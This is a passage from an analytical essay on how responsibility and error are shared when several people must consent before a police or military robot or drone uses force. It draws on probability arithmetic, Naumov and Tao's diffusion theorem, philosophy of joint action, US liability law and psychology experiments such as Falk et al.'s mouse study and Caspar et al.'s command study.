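This simplifies to q² + q = 0.2, so q is about 17%. The break-even point depends heavily on how often the two make the same mistakes:

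| Correlation between errors | Wrongful force by the pair if each still errs 10% of the time | Individual error at which the pair is no better than one careful operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 17.1% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the correlation is 0.5 and sharing the decision raises each person's error rate from 10% to 14%, the pair wrongly uses force in about 8% of harmless cases. This result would fit both Bandura's claim that sharing makes each person less careful and the claim by supporters of joint decisions that a pair is safer than one person. If each person's error rate instead rises to 20%, the pair's rate is 12%, and a lone operator, at 10%, is safer.

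The calculation is the same whether the two take less care because they trust each other or because they expect to feel less guilty. In the earlier example of halved guilt, the officer and the supervisor make the same estimate, so they always make the same errors. The bottom row of the table shows this case, in which any loss of care makes the pair worse than one person.

### The cost of a second consent

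If the officer and the supervisor each recognise a real threat 90% of the time and err independently, they both consent in only 81% of real threats. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both consent in 85.5%. Shared errors therefore weaken the protection that joint consent gives against mistaken uses of force, but they also reduce the number of real threats in which consent is withheld.

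Whether it is worth requiring a second operator's consent depends on how many alarms are real. In 1,000 incidents of which 900 are harmless, one operator would wrongly use force 90 times and miss 10 threats. Two operators judging independently would wrongly use force 9 times and miss 19 threats, which seems better. If only 500 are harmless, the lone operator would make 50 mistakes of each kind, while the pair would wrongly use force 5 times and miss 95 threats. Both would make 100 mistakes, so the second consent is worth having only if wrongful force is worse than failing to stop an attacker. That may be true of a lone man with a knife in an empty car park, but it is much harder to believe of a gunman in a classroom.

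### Discussion, rank and time pressure

The formula does not account for discussion. The British pilot changed his mind after hearing what his colleague had seen, so the crew did more than combine two verdicts. Discussion can make both people less likely to err, but it can also lead them to make the same mistake. For example, a supervisor who hears "he's got a knife" before looking at the screen may be more likely to see a knife.

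The formula also treats the two people as equals. A junior officer may keep quiet about a doubt once a commander has spoken, and a busy supervisor may approve whatever a trusted officer asks for. In either case, one person partly copies the other, so the second consent is a weaker check than it seems. Experiments are needed to measure how far real groups overcome this.

If a man has barricaded himself alone in a house, a refusal does little harm because the pair can look again a minute later. But if he is shooting people, the delay while a supervisor studies the video may be as bad as a refusal. Military rules reflect this urgency. Lewis notes that drone crews may often fire at their own discretion when allied forces are under direct attack and the crew can clearly identify the attackers. But the crew, who may hear the gunfire over the radio, are also least likely to be calm at that point.

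A police agency could estimate much of this before arming a robot. It could have some officers judge recorded incidents alone and others in pairs, and note each officer's verdict before any conversation. It could then compare the two groups to measure how much less careful people are when someone else is checking, and count the mistakes that partners share to measure how closely their errors coincide. The trial would probably understate the effect of expected guilt, because the officers would know that nobody could get hurt.

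## The view that the arrangement decides who is responsible

Officers in such a trial might also behave differently if they knew in advance who would have to explain each decision. People who hold the third view think details like this matter more than how many people take part. For example, if three people watch the same drone video, and one commands while the other two advise her, everyone knows whose decision it is. If each of them instead votes by pressing a button in secret, and the drone fires on two votes, nobody may ever find out who voted to fire.

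### What each member of a team is responsible for

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) describes a drone strike in which everyone does their job well. A soldier sees a man digging in the distance and suspects that he is burying a bomb. A drone sends back close-ups, and analysts correctly conclude that he is. Their commander orders the strike, and the operator fires and kills the man.

Miller calls this a joint action. Each person does his own part on purpose, believing that the parts together will achieve an end they share, and nobody would have that end unless the others did too. Here the end is to kill the man if, and only if, the team knows he is laying a bomb. The operator would not fire without the analysts' finding, and the analysts would not report it unless they expected somebody to act on it.

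In Miller's account, the operator is responsible for hitting the target once he has permission to fire. The analysts are responsible for identifying the man correctly, and they ought to reach their own view, whatever the commander hopes to hear. Each of them, including the soldier, is also responsible for the man's death jointly with the others. Miller places this joint responsibility only in the individual members, whereas many philosophers would place it in the group itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains.

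On this view, people do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, gives burgling a house as an example of joint action. If four people burgle a house, each is a burglar, and it would be odd to call each guilty of a quarter of a burglary.

Miller accepts that team members can be responsible to different degrees. An operator who acts on orders may be less responsible than usual, and commanders should generally face heavier punishment than their subordinates. But these differences come from people's roles, so adding a fourth analyst to the team would not by itself make the other three less responsible.

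An organisation can also decide who has to answer for what. Miller calls this institutional responsibility, the responsibility a person has because of a job. An air force might make the commander alone answerable for the killing, because she accepted the analysts' finding and gave the order. The analysts and the operator would still be morally responsible. Miller adds that organisations can create new moral responsibilities when they design jobs. Once a police force appoints somebody to check that suspects are armed, that person has a duty that perhaps nobody had before. If she approves a shot without looking at the screen, she fails in that duty, even if the officer who fired was careless too.

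Miller's example is easy because the strike goes right. Suppose instead that the man was a farmer, and an analyst claimed to be certain when he was guessing. Miller distinguishes responsibility from blameworthiness, so he could say that the operator, who had good reason to trust the analyst, is responsible for the death but not blameworthy. To decide who is blameworthy, an investigator would still have to find out what each person knew and how carefully each acted.

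### Gaps that sharing closes and gaps it opens

In *The duality of shared responsibility*, the international lawyer Nollkaemper (2018) argues that sharing responsibility can solve one accountability problem and create another. He writes about states, which often act together and then dispute who should pay for the damage.

Sharing responsibility helps when the alternative is to blame one participant for what several did. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru and exhausted its natural resources. If Australia alone had been liable, it might have had to pay for all the damage while its partners paid nothing, and Nauru would have borne any loss Australia could not afford to cover. If all three are liable, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can be made to cover the rest.

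But a new gap in responsibility opens if nobody can tell who did what. Saddam Hussein brought a case against 21 states over the invasion of Iraq, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected it partly because he could not show what each state had done. Participants can also exploit the confusion, as when the Netherlands and the UN each effectively blamed the other in proceedings over people evicted from the UN compound at Srebrenica.

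Nollkaemper finds it plausible that states take their duties less seriously when nobody is likely to hold them responsible. His evidence comes from legal cases and doesn't measure this effect. He also says unclear responsibility can have benefits, because some states might refuse to cooperate if they had to answer for everything that followed. A police supervisor might likewise refuse to approve force through a robot if she expected to take the blame for every mistake.

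States do not feel guilt, so Nollkaemper's argument applies better to organisations than to the members of a crew. After a mistake in a school, for example, Campus Guardian Angel could blame the police for objecting too slowly, and the police could blame the company for not waiting for them. His remedies would help here. The company and the police could agree beforehand who must do what, and record what each did.

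### Who could have prevented the outcome

Agreeing on duties beforehand does not settle how many people should be able to stop a shot. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) define responsibility precisely enough to compare rules. Under their definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the events leading to it, he or she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

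A rule allows diffusion of responsibility, in their sense, if it can lead to an outcome for which two or more people are responsible. Their definition doesn't involve feelings, unlike Bandura's.

Their theorem covers rules under which people act in turn and everyone knows what the others have already done. They call someone a dictator if that person can secure any possible outcome, whatever the others do. They prove that with two people, the only rules that avoid diffusion are dictatorships. With more than two, the only such rules are what they call elected dictatorships, in which the process always reaches a point where one person can settle the matter either way.

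Suppose a dispatcher assigns each incident to one of two commanders, who then decides alone whether to fire. That commander can guarantee either force or restraint, but the dispatcher can guarantee neither, because each commander might choose either one. This arrangement is an elected dictatorship, and only the chosen commander is responsible in each case.

The theorem is easiest to understand by working backward from the last real choice. Whoever makes it could have chosen differently and is therefore responsible for the result. Anyone who could have ruled out that result earlier is responsible too. To avoid diffusion, then, earlier choices must never rule out any result, so the person who chooses last must still have every option. Naumov and Tao's full proof handles complicated sequences by reducing each one to the smallest equivalent rule.

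When two people share a decision, one of them must have the final say. Game theorists have shown that one player in a two-player contest of this kind can always guarantee a win. That player is therefore a dictator, able to secure any outcome from the start.

More than one person can still be responsible when there is a dictator. Suppose a commander can fire at once or consult a lawyer, who can either cancel the strike or return it to her for a final decision. She is a dictator because she can guarantee that the strike happens or that it doesn't. But if the lawyer returns the case and she fires, both are responsible, because he could also have prevented the strike. An agency that wants only one person to be responsible would have to let the lawyer advise without the power to cancel.

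### Three rules for using force

Suppose that, under a two-person rule, a weapon fires only if an officer asks to fire and a supervisor consents. If it fires, both are responsible for the shot, because either could have refused. Neither is a dictator, because neither alone can guarantee that the weapon fires.

This definition gives stranger results when the pair does not use force. If the officer asks and the supervisor refuses, she alone is responsible, since her consent would have been enough for force to be used. But if the officer never asks, nobody is responsible. He could not have guaranteed force, because she might have refused, and she never had a choice to make. If a gunman then kills a child whom a shot would have saved, neither the officer nor the supervisor is responsible for failing to stop him.

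This gap grows if the officer keeps a final choice after the supervisor consents, as he did under the ION lock-out. Then the supervisor can't guarantee that force is used either, because the officer might change his mind. So even if she wrongly refuses consent while a gunman is shooting, nobody is responsible for the failure to stop the gunman.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a real rule with the same structure. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed that he would live. The paper notes that reversing the order does not help.

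If one named person makes the decision, others may advise her, but only she can ensure that force is used or withheld, so she alone is responsible for either choice. This assumes that she fires the weapon herself. If she has to order an operator to fire and he can refuse, the arrangement is in effect a two-person rule, and both are responsible for the shot.

The last rule is a secret majority vote among three monitors. The theorem doesn't cover it because the monitors vote at the same time. Naumov and Tao mention a paper ballot as a way to avoid diffusion without a dictator. It works because any two monitors can outvote the third, so no single monitor can guarantee either result. If all three vote to shoot a man holding a phone, nobody is responsible for shooting him.

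| Decision rule | Responsible if the team uses force | Responsible if the team holds back |
|---|---|---|
| An officer asks, then a supervisor consents | Both | Nobody if the officer never asks; the supervisor if she refuses |
| One named decider with advisers | The decider | The decider |
| A secret majority vote of three | Nobody | Nobody |

### Why the voters are responsible after all

Three people who all choose to shoot a harmless man seem clearly responsible for shooting him. If sharing the decision removed their responsibility, a police chief could free his officers from responsibility for any killing by having three of them vote on it instead of letting one decide.

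The problem is the requirement that a person could have prevented the outcome alone. Naumov and Tao base their definition on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. They take this principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in 1969 in order to argue against it. Frankfurt imagined someone who does wrong willingly, unaware that another person would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. This person couldn't have avoided the act, but he still seems responsible because he did it for his own reasons. Maya is in a similar position, since the man would have been shot without her vote, but she voted to shoot him anyway.

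The definition also gives odd results if the monitors vote aloud, one after another, because Tom's responsibility for voting to fire then depends on how Maya voted. If Maya votes against firing, Tom can make sure the drone holds back by voting against it too. If he votes to fire, Ines can still prevent the shot with her vote. Both are therefore responsible if they vote to fire. But if Maya and Tom both vote to fire, Tom is not responsible under the definition, because Ines might have sided with Maya had he objected.

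Jiang and Naumov mention another definition, under which people are responsible if their own action guaranteed the outcome. This definition closes the gap when an officer never asks to fire, since his silence guarantees that the weapon stays locked. It doesn't close the gap in the secret vote, because no single vote guarantees a shot.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers are too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible for a joint action. On their approach, roughly, a person is responsible if their act contributed to the outcome and they could have avoided contributing. An act contributes if it is a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce the outcome. Maya's and Tom's votes together were enough to fire the weapon, and Tom's alone would not have been, so Maya's vote contributed, even though Ines's vote meant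 the weapon would have fired without it. Maya could have avoided contributing by voting no. The same is true of Tom and Ines, so all three are responsible.

This fits much better with how people ordinarily judge such cases, and with Miller's account. It also means giving up on finding a voting rule that leaves exactly one person responsible. That seems a small loss, since several people can each be fully responsible for a killing.

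A subtler problem arises when a team votes on the reasons for firing instead of on the shot itself. Suppose a policy allows force only if the suspect is armed, is threatening somebody and has no bystanders near him, and the monitors settle each question by majority:

| | Is he armed? | Is he threatening somebody? | Is he clear of bystanders? | Would this person fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | No | No |
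| Tom | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The team fires |

The team fires although each member thinks it shouldn't. Maya helped establish that the man was armed and threatening, but she thought there were bystanders in the way. Each of the others can make a similar excuse. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. They prove that, for a large class of situations, any rule without a dictator must allow this fragmentation if it is to ensure that somebody is always responsible.

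A police force could avoid the worst of this by also asking the monitors to vote on the shot itself. In this example, all three would vote against it. The danger is greater if specialists each answer one question and software combines their answers, because nobody may have to consider the shot as a whole.

### Naming the person who answers for the shot

Axon wanted one person to be answerable for each use of force by its Taser drone. When it announced the drone in June 2022, it said that a human operator would make every decision to use force and would have agreed to take "legal and moral responsibility" for it, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022). This was the first of the company's three laws for such robots. Axon also said that only approved and trained users would be able to activate the system, and that an oversight committee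 should review every use of force.

Agreeing to be responsible can create a duty. An operator who has accepted the job of deciding whether to fire can hardly claim later that he thought the decision was someone else's. But his agreement cannot excuse a supervisor who approves a shot without looking. Axon and an operator also cannot settle between themselves whom a court will hold liable. Axon's wording is therefore more useful as a warning to the operator than as a description of who is responsible in a team.

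In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved a policy that would have let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but only if the chief or one of a few other very senior officers authorised it. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later, so police never used the policy in an emergency.

Letting only senior officers authorize force through a robot would probably have made it rare, and the public would have known whom to question. But the chief would not have been the only person responsible, because an officer would still have had to detonate the explosive and could have refused. The chief might also have known only what officers at the scene told him. If they had described the danger badly, his rank would hardly have helped him correct the mistake.

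### Legal liability when several officers take part

American law has developed ways to hold several officers liable for one use of force, mostly in cases without robots. Scherer argued after the Dallas killing that using a robot left liability the same as if the operator had walked over and placed the bomb himself. He was considering a single operator. With a team, a court would also have to decide which other members took part.

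Under federal civil rights law, people can sue officers who use excessive force, as well as officers who watched it happen and had a realistic opportunity to stop it but did not. Criminal law can also apply. In 2022 a federal jury convicted two Minneapolis officers, Tou Thao and J. Alexander Kueng, of failing to intervene while their colleague Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd. Thao was holding back bystanders at the time.

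Some courts go further for planned operations. In *Boyd v. Benton County* (2004), a police team had thrown a flash grenade into an apartment and burned a woman inside. A federal appeals court held that the whole team could be responsible, not only the officer who threw the grenade, because the others knew of the plan, did not object and took part in the operation. The officers still avoided paying damages because the court found that the law had not been clear enough when they acted.

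If courts treated armed drones similarly, the rules would cover most of the people who share the decision. A supervisor who unlocks the weapon plainly takes part. A monitor who sees that the suspect is holding a phone, and who can stop the drone with a button, has a better opportunity to intervene than many officers on a street. Someone who only relays messages to parents has almost no opportunity. But courts developed these rules for officers who were physically present, and a video delay or a silent radio channel could make it hard to decide what a remote monitor could have done.

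Rank alone is not enough to make someone liable. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that officials are liable for their own misconduct, not simply because their subordinates did wrong. A chief who approved a bombing would therefore be much more open to liability than one who only ran the department. The civil rights law covers people who act with the authority of the state, so it is less clear whether it would cover private operators such as a company's pilots in Austin.

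When several people are liable for the same injury, courts can often require any of them to pay for all of it. Nollkaemper calls this joint and several responsibility, and says national legal systems frequently use it. The victim doesn't have to work out how much of the harm each person caused. The law resembles Miller's view, since adding a defendant doesn't reduce what the others owe the victim. But because employers almost always pay the damages for American police officers, the rule may do more to compensate victims than to make officers careful.

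### Whether expecting to explain oneself improves judgement

Officers who rarely pay damages may still dislike having to explain a bad decision. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to explain one's decisions, and they have studied its effects on judgement for decades. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves judgement only under specific conditions.

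Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached a decision than in whether it turned out well. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say that, and people who have already made up their minds tend to look for ways to defend their decision.

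One of Tetlock's own experiments shows why timing matters. In 1983 he had people read the evidence in a criminal case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Most gave too much weight to whatever they read first. People who knew from the start that they would have to justify their judgement did not make this mistake, but those who learned it only after reading the evidence did.

Accountability can make some judgements worse. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to useful information, but also to irrelevant details. An officer who studies a video more carefully might similarly read too much into a suspect's clothes.

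For an armed drone, these findings suggest telling officers before a shift that reviewers will question each of them about what they saw and why they acted. Officers who learn of a review only after a shooting are more likely to invent justifications. The reviewers should not be known to favour or oppose force.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, studied people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes made mistakes. Those held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy were less likely to miss problems that the aid had failed to report, or to follow its wrong instructions. Accountability might also make an officer check a supervisor's confirmation more carefully, though rank could still discourage him from objecting.

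Another experiment complicates the advice to judge people by how they decide. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those who had to answer for their accuracy did better than those who had to answer for their methods, and the difference grew over time. But the forecasters could learn from many predictions that soon proved right or wrong. Police officers would use an armed robot very rarely, and they would learn much less about their judgement from one death. Reviewers would do better to ask about the officers' methods, and could test their accuracy in training exercises, where the right answer is known.

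None of these experiments put anyone's life at risk, and they mostly gave people more time to think than an officer has during a shooting. Accountability can't improve a decision that people have no time to think about. It is more likely to help in a siege, or before any incident, when a department chooses who must consent and what each person has to check.

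## Experiments on felt responsibility and harm in groups

Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people who act together feel less responsible, and whether they then do more harm. They cannot let volunteers shoot anyone, so they use electric shocks, small sums of money and the lives of mice. Many of the volunteers are students who have never met.

### Shocks chosen alone or together

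Bandura tested his idea in 1975 with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, in *Disinhibition of Aggression through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims*. Their volunteers supervised people doing a decision task and punished poor decisions with electric shocks. The volunteers did not know that the shocks were fake. Some set the strength of each shock alone, while others were told that it would be the average of what several supervisors had chosen. Some volunteers also overheard the people they were punishing described as either perceptive and understanding or little better than animals.

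Volunteers who shared the choice of shock level gave stronger shocks, but how the people receiving the shocks had been described mattered more. Volunteers who had heard those people praised gave weak shocks whether or not they shared the choice. If drone crews behave the same way, sharing a decision should matter least when they have come to see the target as a person. A team responding to a school shooting may not see the shooter that way, because the first thing it hears about him is that he is killing children.

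The averaging makes the result hard to interpret because each supervisor shared the decision with others and also had less influence over the shock. In a team of three, someone who asks for a shock three steps weaker lowers the average by only one step. A supervisor might have chosen a stronger shock because he felt less guilty or because restraint achieved less. He might also have exaggerated his choice to pull the average towards the level he wanted.

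### Killing mice in groups of eight

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, directly examined how much influence people thought they had. They offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to let laboratory mice die. Everyone first watched a video of mice being gassed. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, so the experiment saved some, but the volunteers learned this only afterwards.

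Of these people, 124 each decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing what anyone else chose. Each group had eight mice, and all eight died if even one member took the money. Everyone who took the money got the full €10, whatever the others did.

Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. If groups had no effect, a gap that large would arise about 4 times in 100, so the result is suggestive but not overwhelming. The effect on the mice was much greater because one person was enough to kill a group's mice, and every mouse in all 16 groups died.

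A group member's refusal saved the mice only if the other seven also refused. Falk and colleagues call a person in that position pivotal. Suppose a member thinks there is a probability p that she is pivotal, and the death of the mice would be as bad for her as losing an amount of money C. If she takes the €10, the mice certainly die. If she refuses, they still die unless she is pivotal, so refusing spares her an expected loss of only p × C. She therefore takes the money if:

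p × C < €10

Someone deciding alone is certain to be pivotal, so she refuses the money whenever the loss exceeds €10. If she thinks she has only a 10% chance of being pivotal, she refuses it only when the loss exceeds €100.

She can feel just as guilty and care about the mice as much as before, yet still conclude that refusing would achieve nothing. In Bandura's theory, by contrast, C itself falls because she blames the group. An increase in harm therefore does not show that people's consciences have weakened.

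The volunteers' beliefs support the explanation about influence. Falk and colleagues asked group members how likely it was that all seven others had refused. Those who thought this more likely took the money much less often, with a correlation of −0.54. The wish to excuse taking the money probably did little to lower these estimates, because in a later version of the experiment, 87 uninvolved spectators gave estimates similar to those of the people deciding.

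Most people overestimated their influence. About 41% of group members refused. If each person refuses with that probability, all seven others refuse only about 0.2% of the time, yet half the group members put the chance above 10%. Each person who takes the money weakens everyone else's reason to refuse. Falk and colleagues calculate that if people had accurate beliefs, almost everybody would take the money except those who refuse on principle. They estimate that such people made up 13.6% of the group.

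### Company without a loss of influence

The researchers repeated the experiment with 481 people and a children's cancer charity. Someone deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if nobody kept the money. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups whose members decided at the same time. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in these groups but by less than one point among people deciding alone.

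Of the 481 people, 240 decided in turn, in 30 groups, and could see what earlier members had done. Those who went first had seven companions, but their choice could still make a difference because nobody had yet ruined the donation. Of these first members, 43.3% kept the money, not clearly more than the 39.7% of people who did so alone. Across all members, about 32% kept the money while the donation was intact, compared with about 95% after somebody had ruined it.

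Being in a group therefore did little harm by itself, at least at first. Only 30 people went first, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of being in a group. In the second round, 76.7% of them kept the money. Most of those who had refused the first time had seen someone else destroy the donation anyway, so they had good reason to think refusing was pointless.

The rule in these experiments resembles that of a team in which any one monitor can order force. A two-person rule, which requires both people to agree, gives each a much better reason to refuse. If an officer asks to fire and the supervisor refuses, the man on the screen is not shot, so the supervisor cannot tell herself that he would have been shot anyway. By the reasoning above, she should be about as cautious as if she were deciding alone.

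The officer who asks is tempted instead to be careless. If he expects her to catch half of his mistakes, he can expect a careless request to be half as likely to kill someone as it would be without her check. The ION lock-out limited this temptation by leaving him the final choice after she consented, when nobody would check him again. Falk and colleagues did not test a rule that required everyone's consent, so this remains a prediction.

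### Guilt, regret and control

Experiments on what people feel need other measures, because behaviour alone cannot show whether someone has a clear conscience. *Responsibility Attribution in Groups and Individuals* (Mynatt and Sherman, 1975) found that people deciding in groups felt less responsible and made riskier choices than people deciding individually. Riskier choices are not necessarily more harmful, though. For an officer facing a possible gunman, both firing and waiting are risky.

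A Japanese experiment came closer to testing harm because an absent stranger could lose money. *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* (Hayashida, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 19 people who pressed a key either alone or at the same moment as the experimenter. Each press produced a tone whose pitch showed whether the stranger would lose nothing, 1 yen or 200 yen. Participants could not predict the tone or choose to spare the stranger.

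Afterwards, the volunteers rated whether they had felt guiltier alone or together, on a scale from 1 (together) to 7 (alone). Their median answer for the 200-yen losses was 6. So the volunteers felt less guilty when someone else pressed too, even though both people had obviously caused the loss. But the other person was the experimenter, who had also told them to press, so they may have felt less guilty because they were following instructions. Since nobody could refuse, the experiment cannot show whether feeling less guilty would have made them do more harm.

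In *Joining a Group Diverts Regret and Responsibility Away from the Individual*, El Zein and Bahrami (2020) ran two experiments, with 125 and 496 people, in which participants could choose a lottery alone or vote on one with a group. People were more likely to join the group after choosing alone and getting a bad result. Once in the group, they gave less weight to how much they might regret the outcome. The stakes were only money, but an officer who has made one bad shot might similarly want a supervisor's approval before the next, partly to protect themselves from regret.

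A person's sense of agency, the experience of controlling an action and its effects, may also fall when somebody else could act. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, by Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), the main analysis covered 20 people who watched a balloon inflate on a screen while in a brain scanner. They lost a few points for stopping it and many more if it burst. In half the trials, they believed another player could stop the balloon for them.

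The researchers compared only trials in which the volunteers stopped the balloon themselves, so the volunteers had just as much control over the result whether or not the other player was there. Even so, they rated their control about half a point lower when the other player was there, on a scale from 1 to 8. The true difference could plausibly be as small as a tenth of a point or as large as a whole point.

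The balloon burst in about 6 of 30 trials with the other player and 10 of 30 without. That player was really a computer program that sometimes stepped in, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people work together. But it shows how a second operator could reduce someone's sense of control and still prevent mistakes.

The other player in this game was more a possible replacement than a partner. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020) reviewed research of this kind in *Social Agency as a continuum* and proposed that cooperating closely raises people's sense of agency, while being with others but cooperating little lowers it. Two people who move a sofa together can both feel that they moved it. A drone crew talking through a strike may be more like them than like the balloon players. But the review also suggests that subordinates in a hierarchy feel less agency, so cooperation might not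 raise a junior sensor operator's sense of agency much.

A robot that does part of the work could have a similar effect to a human colleague. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Human-Robot Teams*, by Brauckhoff and Kunold, cites research by Ciardo and colleagues (2018) in which people reported less agency after successfully completing a task with a robot. If that carries over to weapons, an officer without a supervisor might still feel less in control because software helps to aim or steer.

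### Giving orders and following them

Most teams that use force divide the roles, so one person gives permission and another fires. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had women take turns in three roles. A commander could order an agent to give real, painful electric shocks to a "victim" who sat facing her, and each shock earned the commander and the agent €0.05. In another condition, the agent chose for herself and kept the money. The analyses included 35 women in the first experiment and 31 in the second.

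Afterwards, the women rated how responsible they had felt in each role. In the first experiment, agents who chose freely while the commander only watched gave an average of 89%. The ratings for commanders and agents together were:

| Who decided | Agent | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| The commander, in the first experiment | 41% | 81.5% |
| The commander, in the second experiment | 37% | 90% |
| The commander, but a computer could change her order at random | 36% | 64% |
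| The agent, who could ignore the commander's instruction | 83% | 42% |

Felt responsibility mostly followed the power to decide. Agents did not feel much less responsible with a commander present if they could ignore her, which supports the view that the arrangement matters more than the number of people. The two ratings add up to more than 100% in three of the four rows and to exactly 100% when the computer intervened, so people did not seem to divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them. However, the women knew they would play every role, and commanders may have given high ratings because they thought they ought to feel responsible.

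In the first experiment, women ordered more shocks as commanders (about 32 in 60 trials) than they gave as agents choosing freely (about 29). In the second, they ordered fewer (about 31) than they gave (about 36). Caspar and colleagues suggest that agents gave more shocks in the second experiment because the victim could no longer tell who had decided, so the agents could hide behind the commander. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs testing in another experiment before anyone relies on it. If it is right, making clear who chose to fire could restrain people even if the same number took part.

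Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that a division of labour can make harm easier and that a colleague's refusal can prevent it. In the best-known version, 65% of volunteers obeyed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were dangerous shocks, up to the maximum. Caspar and colleagues note that this rose to 92.5% when someone else physically delivered the shocks. But Milgram also reported in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that only 10% continued to the end when two fellow volunteers, who were really actors, showed them that they could refuse by doing so themselves.

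### Estimates of time as a measure of agency

Caspar and colleagues also asked people to estimate the time between a key press and a tone, a measure that doesn't rely on what people say about their own responsibility. People tend to judge this gap as shorter when they press the key deliberately than when the tone follows an involuntary twitch, so many psychologists treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

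In the first experiment, agents estimated the gap at 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders estimated it at 475 when they only watched and 477 when they gave the order. Caspar and colleagues concluded that the agent's lost sense of agency did not pass to the commander. If so, perhaps nobody in a team fully feels that the act is theirs, even though the commanders said they felt highly responsible.

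But the measure might be more sensitive to pressing a key than to deciding what happens. The second experiment checked this by giving commanders their own key for sending orders, and their estimates still did not differ clearly between conditions. However, the gap commanders judged now included the agent's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable. Caspar and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the result but could not rule it out.

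Suzuki and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*. In their virtual reality experiment, people perceived the gap as shortened just as much when they took no intentional action, provided that what they saw and felt was otherwise the same. The shortening may therefore come from seeing one event cause another, whoever caused it. Silver and colleagues also report that several studies found little or no relation between this kind of measure and people's own judgements of agency.

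The effects of harm are inconsistent too. In the first shock experiment, people's estimates were 13 milliseconds longer when the victim received a shock. In the Japanese experiment, a 200-yen loss made estimates about 60 milliseconds shorter when people pressed alone and about 40 milliseconds longer when they pressed with the experimenter. If shorter estimates mean more agency, harm reduced agency in the first experiment and increased it among people acting alone in the second. The tasks differed in many ways, but these results are poor evidence of how culpable a commander feels. Her own rating of her culpability is probably better evidence, even though she may be trying to look conscientious.

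### How outsiders punish members of a group

Other people may also blame a group's members less, whatever the members feel. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) had 1,002 Americans read short stories and rate how much punishment a character deserved, from 1 to 7. In one story, Stacey realises that a climbing harness is faulty but still straps Kate into it and sends her up a cliff, and Kate falls to her death. About half the readers saw stories about a lone wrongdoer like Stacey, and the rest saw versions in which three people did the same thing together.

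When someone died, readers wanted less punishment for a member of a group of three than for a lone offender, whether the death was deliberate or accidental. When an attempted murder failed, they punished group members about as much as lone offenders. A failed murder attempt involves the same malice as a successful one, so readers do not seem to have punished group members less because they thought the members' intentions were weaker. Keshmirian and colleagues infer that readers thought each member had caused less of the death.

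They tested this explanation with 752 people in the United States and Britain, comparing injuries such as a broken leg with offensive acts that have no obvious victim, such as desecrating a grave. If people go easier on group members because each seems to have caused less harm, this leniency should shrink when the act does little harm. The leniency did shrink, and a further experiment with 479 people found the same. The evidence is still indirect, since desecrating a grave differs from breaking a leg in many other ways.

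According to Keshmirian and colleagues, an earlier study of court records found that judges gave lone offenders harsher sentences than group offenders for the same crime, but a follow-up experiment on imaginary robberies found no difference. The stories Keshmirian and colleagues used mostly involved more serious harm, which might explain why they found a clearer effect.

These stories also give everyone the same part, whereas an officer and a supervisor do different things. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado (*Spreading the blame*, 2009), people counted triangles in a team with three computer players and then said how responsible each player was for the team's result. The researchers varied the rule for combining the players' answers into one result, and people took this rule into account when they assigned responsibility.

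*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) likewise found that blame depends on how a person could have made a difference. People blamed a player who failed more heavily if a teammate whose success was also needed had succeeded. They blamed the player less if the successful teammate could have done the job instead. By this logic, an officer who freezes after his supervisor has agreed to stop a gunman would get much of the blame, because her consent was useless unless he acted.

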